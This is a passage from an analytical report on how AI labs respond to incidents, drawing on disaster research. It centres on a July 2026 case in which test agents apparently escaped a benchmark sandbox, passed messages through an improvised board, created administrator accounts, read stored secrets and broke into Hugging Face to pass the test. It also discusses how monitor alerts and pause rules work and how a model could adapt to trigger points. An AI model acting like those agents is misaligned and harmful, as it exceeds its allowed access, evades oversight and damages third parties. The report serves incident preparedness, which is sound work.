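But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision, after most usage had moved to a newer model. Users had no emergency to weigh against their loss, and many might have given it up willingly if they had believed it was causing serious harm. Practical dependence may also be a bigger obstacle than affection. A hospital that uses an AI system to schedule operations has good reason to object to losing it overnight, however its staff feel about it.

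### What to expect if there are demands or objections

If an attacker or an AI system makes credible threats, some of the people most exposed to the threats will want to give in, mostly because they fear what will happen if the company refuses. Only a few are likely to feel any loyalty to whoever is threatening them. Reliable information from outside could change their minds quickly. Responders will be tempted to keep talking because it feels safer than acting, even when the delay helps the other side.

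If a company shuts down a popular system, most users will probably accept it. A small, determined minority will protest, and a few will try to keep the system running or build a copy. Customers who depend on the system for essential work will press the company to restore it, and executives may do so before they know it is safe.

The evidence for these predictions is weaker than the evidence about delay, leadership, public behaviour or warnings. It comes from a few famous hostage cases, a syndrome with no agreed definition, criminals who wanted money, and protests in which nobody was trying to stop an emergency. The prediction that some users will object is the best supported, because users of GPT-4o did so twice. There is hardly any evidence about how people would bargain with an AI system.

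## How staff behaved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The July 2026 incident is the best available check on the predictions because OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dated accounts of it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software, and had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to pass the test.

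Nearly all the information about what staff did comes from the two companies. The fullest source is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. It contains some facts that are more believable because they are unflattering, but OpenAI chose what to include. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days they spent at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They examined how the models behaved. Their scope did not include OpenAI's own investigation or checking the claims in its report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. Their review therefore cannot confirm who at OpenAI knew what, or when.

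### What people saw and did

Times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around Tuesday 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
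| Saturday 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal server |
| Sunday 5 July | Responders find that someone or something has taken administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| Tuesday 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt server |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff eventually cut them off |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
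| Friday 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| Sunday 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03, and responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs, contacts Hugging Face again and finds the link |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the attack |

Staff began stopping the tests about 54 days after the first observation and 22 days after the June alert. By the next day they had blocked new tests completely. The break-in at Hugging Face began 46 days after the first observation and 14 days after the June alert.

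These totals cover several models and many separate runs, and testing stopped for two or three days in early July, so they do not measure one long hesitation. The response on 19 July is better evidence of how fast staff moved once they treated something as an incident. They took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs, which fits the guess that a lab would need hours rather than minutes. Meanwhile, by 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's secure stores, and by 16:48 one of them had created an administrator account.

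All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, one of them over the Independence Day holiday. The alert on 19 July arrived at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday, San Francisco time. The attack on Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. Thin weekend staffing may have slowed both companies, though some on-call staff may have been in other time zones.

### What OpenAI's staff made of the signs

The responders who investigated the scanning on 27 June traced it to the right test rather than mistaking it for a fault. They also saw that agents were using a server both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI reports this advice without the reasoning behind it. A likely reason is that models in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so staff had an obvious innocent explanation for a scan that would have been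 alarming elsewhere. This is close to the prediction that staff would take the first signs for somebody's experiment, though in this case the scanning did come from an experiment and was still dangerous.

The response on 5 July fits the predictions less well. Evidence from the World Trade Center suggested that a more alarming sign might not make people act much sooner. OpenAI responders took a server offline the same day they found they had lost control of it, and a rebuilt one was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident. But the server had already failed, so they lost almost nothing by taking it offline. Deciding to stop a test that was running normally would have been harder.

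Responders then fixed the problems they understood. They removed a shared password, blocked the routes that the agents had used and reported the flaw to the maker of the server software. As in Turner's cases, a familiar hazard took up people's attention, here a software flaw of the kind security teams know well. The less familiar problem was that the models kept looking for ways around their restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

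The people who might have connected these events did not have all the facts. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the 5 July response did not know about the board or why communication between the agents mattered. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, and it is what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy. It is the closest match between this incident and the older research. The incubation period was about six and a half weeks, which is short by Turner's standards.

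Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave reporters a different explanation. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes him as saying that models now have so many capabilities that people can lose track of any one capability. That may be true of the models' skill in general, but it does not explain the decision on 27 June, when staff could see the behaviour.

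### How much hindsight distorts the picture

Hindsight may make the June decision look worse than it was. We know which alert preceded the break-in, but not how many similar alerts during hacking tests came to nothing. If there had been hundreds, letting the run continue was an understandable mistake. If this was the first time that agents had been caught leaving one another messages and moving through the network, the mistake was much worse, and the May observation makes it look worse still. OpenAI has been inconsistent about this, writing in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

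Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI paused its tests about a week later, and the break-in followed soon after they resumed. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out why the agents were behaving this way, and had not resumed testing until they could prevent that behaviour.

Acting on the May observation might have achieved more. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team saw the message board, OpenAI started training a new, highly persistent model that could read what earlier agents had left there. OpenAI confirms in its report that the agents behind the attack came from a model trained while the board and the unintended internet access were available.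 If somebody had closed both in late May, that model might have learned less about getting around its restrictions, though this can't be tested.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The comparison is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved that system using what it learned about the agents' behaviour. A monitoring tool did alert staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if whoever received it had reached a different conclusion.

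### Who could stop the tests

We cannot use the OpenAI incident to test the prediction, drawn from Piper Alpha, that engineers would ask permission before an expensive shutdown. The word "advised" suggests that on-call staff were not the only people with a say on 27 June, but we don't know who would have made the decision, or whether anyone wanted to stop the run and held back. We also don't know how staff spent the five and a half hours on 19 July. They may have been working out what the alert meant, looking for someone with authority, or finding out how to stop so many runs at once. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who may stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt, but companies often tighten their rules after an accident whether or not the rules were to blame.

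Staff took much longer to shut everything down than to decide to begin. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used to pass messages. OpenAI reports that staff had shut down all work involving the family of research models by 23 July, but it also says that it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. It was handling little traffic, so the delay may have done no harm. But this was ten days after the first runs were stopped, and throughout that time OpenAI could not be sure what was still running.

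Staff seem to have stayed at their posts, as predicted. OpenAI describes a response that drew on teams from across the company and reported regularly to executives. Hugging Face thanked employees who had worked around the clock. Such thanks are thin evidence, because companies tend to thank their staff after a crisis however it went, and they do not show how tired people became or whether fatigue led to mistakes. We also do not know how well OpenAI's enlarged response group agreed on who was in charge, which is where the typology of old and new tasks predicts trouble.

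### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, their last recorded action came nearly two and a half days later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access.

It is less clear when a person at Hugging Face first understood what was happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the break-in after connecting several signals. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. But according to Noze's summary of Hugging Face's later technical report, several security tools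 raised signals, the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way.

These accounts are consistent if software detected something early and people understood its importance late. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the agents' first probes looked too minor to pass on. That would make Hugging Face another example of evidence that seems harmless until someone sees all of it. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS article, also helped write the post-mortem it describes, so the article is not independent confirmation.

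In its disclosure, Hugging Face does not say how long it took to page anyone. The company says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Paging was presumably slower than that over the weekend of the attack.

The clearest case of improvisation came when Hugging Face tried to work out what the intruder had done. The team wanted AI models to help it go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the task. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis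 then took hours instead of the usual days.

When the planned tool failed, staff kept the same aim and found another tool, a pattern disaster researchers would recognise. Experiments on AI advice had raised the worry that responders would trust an AI system too much, but they did not test a system that declines to help. Without a list of what GLM-5.2 got wrong, it is impossible to tell whether Hugging Face's staff relied on it too heavily. They were cautious in at least one respect. According to SANS, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies because they could not tell leftover test code from hidden malicious software.

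The refusals also exposed a risk that Hugging Face could not have assessed at the time, because it did not know which model was behind the attack. If it had turned to OpenAI for help, it might have sent its evidence to the same model that had broken in.

### Two investigations of one attack

For several days the two companies investigated the same events separately. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel the passwords. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

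Each company had part of the information needed to find the link. It is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had noticed the server's name before that conversation or understood what it meant. Staff did not find the link until four days after Hugging Face's public notice, but once they compared specific passwords and accounts, they needed less than a day. This supports the prediction that organisations would be slow to exchange information, although neither side appears to have been reluctant to talk. OpenAI's staff did not know they had anything to tell until they had investigated their own alert.

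The Tom's Hardware headline gives a harsher impression. The ten days it mentions run from the break-in to OpenAI's confirmation, and OpenAI says it had known for only about a day by then. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees first saw signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which is consistent with that account. If the account is right, the delay came from ignorance rather than concealment, and ignorance is arguably more worrying in a company testing models that can attack software.

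Other organisations found out later still. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its original statement that the models had used accounts on four outside services during the attack and that it was still notifying the owners. Forlini reports that Hugging Face updated its post the next day to clarify that the agents had got into an unprotected application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and had not compromised Modal itself.

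### How outsiders reacted

The incident provides very little evidence about how the public behaves in an emergency. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Nobody had a reason to flee, hoard supplies or withdraw money. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the predictions about bargaining did not apply either.

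Hugging Face advised its users in general to replace their access tokens, the codes that let programs use their accounts, and this may have led to an evacuation shadow. We cannot tell whether it did without knowing how many users replaced their tokens, or how many users of other services took similar precautions.

Contrary to the prediction that something essential would be missing, Hugging Face's first notice was fairly complete. The company explained what had happened and what to do, and listed the public services that appeared to be safe. It was vague about when the attack had taken place, but acknowledged that it did not yet know whether customers' or partners' data had been affected. OpenAI's first notice left out more. The company said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the May observation or the June alert. Willison's timeline of the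 August talk also omits them. They appear in the documents OpenAI published on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

Rumour is harder to assess. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an autonomous system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the public did not yet know whose system it was. Even after OpenAI came forward, one Tom's Hardware reader guessed that something behind the scenes had forced the company to take the blame. This comment illustrates how people fill gaps in information, but it is not evidence of how widely such theories spread.

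Specialists mostly responded by asking for more information. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI director, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Security professionals also organised quickly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on 27 July, six days after OpenAI came forward, and hundreds of chief information security officers had reviewed it. This resembles the convergence of helpers on a disaster site, except that these helpers arrived after the attack was over and so could not get in the responders' way.

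The legal consequences were still unsettled. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone knew that another AI company was responsible. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, and the Cloud Security Alliance listed liability among the open questions. Technological accidents have often led to years of argument over blame, but the two companies were publicly on good terms. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the statement in which OpenAI admitted what its models had done. Hugging Face had reasons to stay friendly, since it needed OpenAI's evidence to finish its investigation, and OpenAI was giving Hugging Face's security team special access to its models.

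## What the findings mean for an AI lab's incident plan

Engineers who see a strange alert will ask their colleagues about it before they act, and a plan that forbids this will probably fail. But a lab can decide in advance on a time limit for checking and what staff must do if they are still unsure when it runs out. It can also decide who may shut a system down, where volunteers should report and what to tell customers. All of these choices have drawbacks, and a lab that hasn't thought them through may drop a rule the first time it is inconvenient.

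### OpenAI's August 2026 protocol

After the July incident, OpenAI announced a pause-by-default rule. Automated monitors examine its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment immediately.

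Most groups in the smoke-filled room experiment did nothing when they were unsure. Under OpenAI's rule, a group that is still in doubt has to stop the test, and anyone who wants to continue has to supply the evidence.

Parts of the protocol were unfinished when OpenAI published it. The company was still building the software that would stop a test if nobody answered a page. It also had not settled who would decide whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify other companies or restart.

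The term "false positive" may cause more trouble. The scanning alert of 27 June was correct, but OpenAI's staff had traced it to a hacking test, and staff in the same position today might well record it as a false positive. A stricter rule would let a run continue only if staff could show that the activity had not happened or that somebody had authorised that particular behaviour. Tracing the activity to a test would not be enough. This rule would cause many more pauses during hacking tests, in which models are meant to behave like attackers.

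A pause also needs a rule for ending it. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, agents were back on the internet within about a day. Before restarting, a lab could require a written explanation of why the model behaved as it did and the agreement of someone outside the team that wants to restart. This could delay research for days or weeks when nobody can find the reason.

### What other labs have published

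Other labs have published less about the first hour. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised procedures for stolen model weights and for severe misuse of a released model, and exercises to practise them. xAI's August 2025 risk framework says the company would contact law enforcement about an imminent catastrophe and, if necessary, temporarily shut down the system involved. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework mostly covers what the company will do when tests show that a model has gained a dangerous ability. None of these documents sets a time limit in minutes for staff decisions.

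Labs may have stricter rules that they keep private. They have some reason to, because an attacker, or a model that reads the plan, could stay just below a published threshold. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules exist. Publishing a time limit for staff would also reveal much less than publishing what the monitors look for.

### How quickly the margin disappears

Response time is the total time taken by detection, recognition, authorisation and shutdown. OpenAI's protocol allows 30 minutes for notification and 30 for the decision. If stopping the runs takes another 15 minutes, these three steps could take 75 minutes.

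Whether 75 minutes is fast enough depends on when you start counting. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents extracted their first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July and had taken credentials from several of its machines by 17:58, 13 hours and 20 minutes later. But they ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07, only an hour and 51 minutes before they had those credentials. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents were reading stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

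The table compares the protocol with these three intervals, on the assumption that a deputy responds 30 minutes after an unanswered page and that each of three managers takes 25 minutes to reach and persuade.

| | As planned | Unanswered page | Three approvals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Waiting for a deputy | 0 | 30 min | 0 | 30 min |
| Deciding whether the alarm is false | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
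| Approvals | 0 | 0 | 75 min | 75 min |
| Stopping the runs | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| **Total** | **75 min** | **105 min** | **150 min** | **180 min** |
| Margin against 13 h 20 min | 12 h 5 min | 11 h 35 min | 10 h 50 min | 10 h 20 min |
| Margin against 2 h 40 min | 85 min | 55 min | 10 min | 20 min too late |
| Margin against 1 h 51 min | 36 min | 6 min | 39 min too late | 69 min too late |

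Even the slowest response would fit easily within the longest interval, but that comparison is too generous because the agents had already stolen secrets when the interval began, and staff might not have noticed anything until much later. For the shorter intervals, approvals are the main problem. If staff contacted all three managers at once, the approvals would add 25 minutes instead of 75, although staff would still have to wait for the slowest manager. Letting the on-call engineer decide would save all 75 minutes.

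The example also leaves out the longest delays of the summer. OpenAI starts timing when a monitor detects something, and the 30-minute limit on the decision applies only to alerts severe enough to page people. Hugging Face's tools reportedly rated their alerts too low. An alert rated too low would never start the countdown to a pause, so a lab also needs to review a sample of its minor alerts. This review would take skilled people away from other work, and they would nearly always find nothing.

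### What false pauses would cost

A pause-by-default rule is cheap only if severe alerts are rare. The figures below are all assumptions. Staff can clear 80 percent of false alerts within half an hour, and each of the rest leads to a four-hour pause. An hour's pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and lost work, and a serious incident would do $500 million of harm.

| False severe alerts a year | Needless pauses | Yearly cost | Reduction in the yearly chance of a serious incident that would justify it |
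|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | $0.8 million | 0.16 percentage points |
| 500 | 100 | $8 million | 1.6 percentage points |
| 2,500 | 500 | $40 million | 8 percentage points |

The rule is worth having at 50 false alerts a year even if it prevents very little, but at 2,500 it would have to prevent a great deal. Staff would also get more than three severe alerts in an average 12-hour shift, above the limit of two incidents that Google's handbook recommends. They would probably start clearing alerts without checking them properly and so stop following the rule in practice.

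Interrupting a large training run could cost far more than $20,000 an hour. If the run used 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, the chips alone would cost $200,000 an hour. A lab might spend longer checking before it stops its largest runs, but those runs may also involve its most capable models. Better monitors, and tools that pause one agent instead of a whole experiment, would reduce the cost of interruptions without making the lab wait longer to act.

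### Who may stop a system

The managers of Claymore and Tartan kept pumping oil towards a burning platform partly because they lacked permission to stop. A written plan can address this problem by naming who may pause a run, disconnect a data centre, warn another company or restart a system. A lab could let any on-call engineer pause a run alone but require two people to restart it, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart. With this rule, some engineers would pause runs unnecessarily, and an attacker who had taken over an engineer's account could pause them deliberately.

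Toyota's factories have long used a similar rule. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they cannot fix the fault by the time the car reaches a set point, the line stops. General Motors learned the system at a plant it ran jointly with Toyota in Fremont, California, but struggled to introduce it at its own plant in Van Nuys. Former employees told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that managers there still cared most about keeping the line moving. At an AI lab, engineers will hesitate to use a written right to pause if they see a colleague criticised for using it. Executives could easily thank people in public for reasonable pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, though staff will take more notice of who gets promoted.

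Each person with decision rights needs a deputy who can act when that person is asleep or away. If each person answers 90 percent of pages, an engineer alone will miss one in ten, and an engineer and a deputy will both miss one in a hundred, provided their absences are unrelated. Both are more likely to be away on a holiday weekend, so the deputy should preferably live in another time zone. The lab should also check that its security, safety and communications plans do not all name the same deputy.

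Keeping one person awake and on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Covering safety, security and research this way would take about 13 people, and a deputy for each would double that. Paging people at home is much cheaper, but sleep researchers find that people commonly think less clearly for the first half-hour or so after waking, which is about as long as OpenAI gives them to decide. This is another reason to have a default that does not depend on a good decision by someone who has just woken up.

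In an incident that lasts days, the lab also has to make people go home. It can set shift lengths in advance and have each incident leader write down the reasons for major decisions before handing over. It can also pay for emergency childcare and give staff time to call home. These measures are inexpensive, but each handover takes time, and staff can lose information in the process.

### Volunteers and backup channels

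Colleagues will crowd into the main chat channel regardless of the plan. A lab can give them somewhere else to go, where one person records what each volunteer knows and passes names to the incident leader. The same person could take reports from customer support and outside researchers. This takes a capable employee away from the investigation and may delay a useful clue, but otherwise the incident leader has to answer everyone.

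Responders also need a communication channel that the failing system cannot access. According to OpenAI, the agents in the July incident held every type of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform by 16:28 on 12 July. Anyone with those tokens might have been able to read what staff were writing about the attack. A week later, agents read secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

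A backup channel therefore needs separate accounts, passwords and devices, and a printed list of phone numbers. The lab has to pay for equipment it rarely uses, and conversations on the backup channel may leave no record for investigators. Staff will probably forget how to log in unless they use the channel every month or so. The lab also needs an AI model from another source to help read logs, in case its usual model refuses to help, as happened at Hugging Face, or is itself the attacker.

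### Customers and other companies

A lab can write most of a public warning before it knows what has gone wrong, using a form with a space for each of the five parts of a complete warning. Lawyers can approve the standard wording in advance, so they need to check only the facts during an incident. The lab should also prepare a correction and an all-clear, which Hawaii's emergency managers lacked in 2018. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and customers who disconnect a service unnecessarily will be annoyed. Prepared wording can also mislead if staff leave in reassuring phrases that no longer apply.

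Labs could compare evidence faster than OpenAI and Hugging Face did if they exchanged the names and phone numbers of security staff who answer at all hours. Each lab would need to decide beforehand what those people may disclose without asking a lawyer. An impostor could exploit the arrangement, so staff should call back on a number they already have. Sharing details early is also commercially risky, because the other company may be a competitor and the suspicion may be mistaken.

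### What the law requires, and when

Reporting deadlines fall well after the first hours of an incident. California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and uses a standard of "reasonable belief", so a company cannot wait until it is certain (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The amended New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

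In the European Union, the deadlines come from a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Companies that do not sign it must show equivalent compliance in another way.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
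| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

These deadlines can mislead a lab that builds its plan around them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the July incident did not meet the reporting threshold. To be reportable, an incident must usually involve a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in losses. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases the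 risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Even if the July incident had qualified, OpenAI, which discovered its part in the attack on 20 July, could have waited until 4 August to report it.

California's rules may become stricter. OpenAI itself wants a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced further AI measures on 30 September, so a lab's lawyers need to check the deadlines regularly. A report to a state office does not warn the company under attack, so the lab also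 needs its own rule for warning that company.

### How much outside guidance says about people

Most published guidance on AI emergencies deals with technology and institutions. Somani and colleagues come fairly close to addressing human behaviour when they recommend clear escalation protocols and regular training exercises for developers. Their other main recommendations cover areas such as shared definitions, better tests and containment methods, and include no remedy for staff who see an alert and explain it away.

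Gruetzemacher leaves out detecting and verifying an incident, where disaster research finds much of the delay. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets or shut down nuclear reactors, and says that a system should disconnect if its circuit breaker fails. Circuit breakers avoid human hesitation, but somebody has to choose the trigger. China introduced them in its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they halted trading twice and critics blamed them for encouraging investors to sell before the next halt. A model with information about the trigger point might also adapt to it.

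For a system that resists, Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly severe measures, each needing approval from a higher level. Requiring approval is reasonable for something as harmful as cutting off electricity, but it adds the kind of delay that used up the margin in the timing example. Gruetzemacher usefully predicts that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. The same should hold inside a lab, where an executive will find it easier to turn off a product if they know customers have a working substitute.

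The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a framework that sets out what security teams should do before, during and after an AI incident. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, summarises it as a series of tasks, such as listing every AI tool, monitoring prompts and outputs, and bringing together engineers, lawyers and security staff. His own advice is more about people. He tells companies to add AI to their existing incident plan and keep the same leaders and procedures, because staff already know them.

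Disaster research supports building on an existing security plan, since the Incident Command System works best among people who use it routinely. But familiar habits can lead staff to treat an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one, as OpenAI's responders did with the compromised server in early July. The plan therefore needs at least one new question: what was the model trying to do?

Governments have given more attention to prevention than to response. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines that divide an AI emergency into four phases, from preparation to recovery, but say that they are more interested in prevention than in emergency response. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked gaps in emergency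 response and cross-border exercises. A lab therefore cannot assume that the government office it calls will know what to do.

### Whether rehearsal helps

Organisations rehearse mainly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, and live drills, in which they carry out the steps. There is less evidence for either than their popularity suggests. In 2004, Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff for mass casualties and concluded that drills could be effective but that the evidence was limited. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants gained knowledge and confidence and that exercises exposed gaps in plans. Researchers usually measure these effects soon after the exercise, and people who feel confident do not necessarily act faster in a real emergency.

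Unannounced drills are more informative because researchers can time them. In 1991 Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime reported on five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, England. When staff only rang the alarm bell, some people were still in the station about 15 minutes later. When staff watched on cameras and announced exactly what to do, everyone was out in under six minutes. The sample was small and came from one station, but the difference was large, and a tabletop exercise could not have revealed it.

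People also learn only what they practise. Most of the World Trade Center survivors had recently taken part in a fire drill, yet slightly more than half had never used the towers' stairs before the attacks. Drills generally took people to a meeting point on their own floor. At the investment bank Morgan Stanley, the security chief, Rick Rescorla, made employees walk down the stairs, and nearly all of the roughly 2,700 people the bank had in the south tower survived. This is weaker evidence for drills than its popularity as an example suggests, because the bank's offices were below the floors the plane hit, and most other people below those floors survived too.

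A good exercise is also wasted if nobody acts on it. In July 2004 about 300 officials rehearsed a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and stranded many of its residents. The exercise was a good forecast of Katrina, but a lack of money delayed the follow-up work, and important parts of the plan were still incomplete when Katrina struck 13 months later.

A tabletop exercise is a cheap way for a lab to find out whether executives, lawyers and engineers disagree about who decides. It doesn't measure delay well, because a participant can say "I would call the head of security" and the discussion moves on without anyone checking whether the call would be answered. A lab could instead send staged alerts to its on-call staff, including at weekends, and time how long they take to pause a harmless test run. Google has deliberately disabled some of its own systems in yearly exercises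 since 2006, so the idea is familiar to engineers.

Staged alerts take up staff time, and if there are too many, people may assume that a real one is a drill. Hawaii's false missile alert shows that people can also mistake a drill for a real emergency. The lab should therefore limit what a drill can affect and have someone supervise it.

### Plans that only reassure

Dynes and Quarantelli both argued that planning is a continuing process and that the written plan is only one of its products. People who plan together learn what the others do, whom to call and where they disagree, and they can still use this knowledge when the emergency differs from the scenario. Dynes and Quarantelli also thought that planners should start from how people usually behave, because an emergency is a bad time to ask people to behave differently. The argument for continuing to plan is persuasive but hard to test,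 because organisations that plan together regularly may also be better run in other ways.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke more harshly calls plans "fantasy documents" when they promise control over events that nobody has ever controlled. One example is the oil industry's plan for Prince William Sound, Alaska, which described how companies would clean up a spill of 200,000 barrels, although nobody had ever recovered more than a small part of such a large spill at sea. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the barge that was supposed to deliver equipment within about five hours was out of service, and it took about 14 hours to arrive. Clarke thinks such plans mainly persuade regulators and the public that a risk is acceptable. The people who write them often believe them too, which makes the plans more dangerous than lies.

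A lab can't reasonably wait for a disaster before writing an incident plan, so its first plan for any new danger will have no record of success. Even so, the lab shouldn't promise more than anyone has tested. Nobody has shown that a lab could find and delete every copy of a capable model that had spread across the internet and was resisting deletion, so a plan based on doing this would be a fantasy document in Clarke's sense. The plan can reasonably include waking a deputy and pausing a test run, because a lab can practise both every week.

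OpenAI's protocol contains numbers, so it is easier to check than most plans. The company could publish how often its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes, how long the slowest tenth of responses take, and how many severe alerts end in a pause. Poor figures would be somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI, but without any figures outsiders can't tell whether the protocol works at 5 a.m. on a Sunday.
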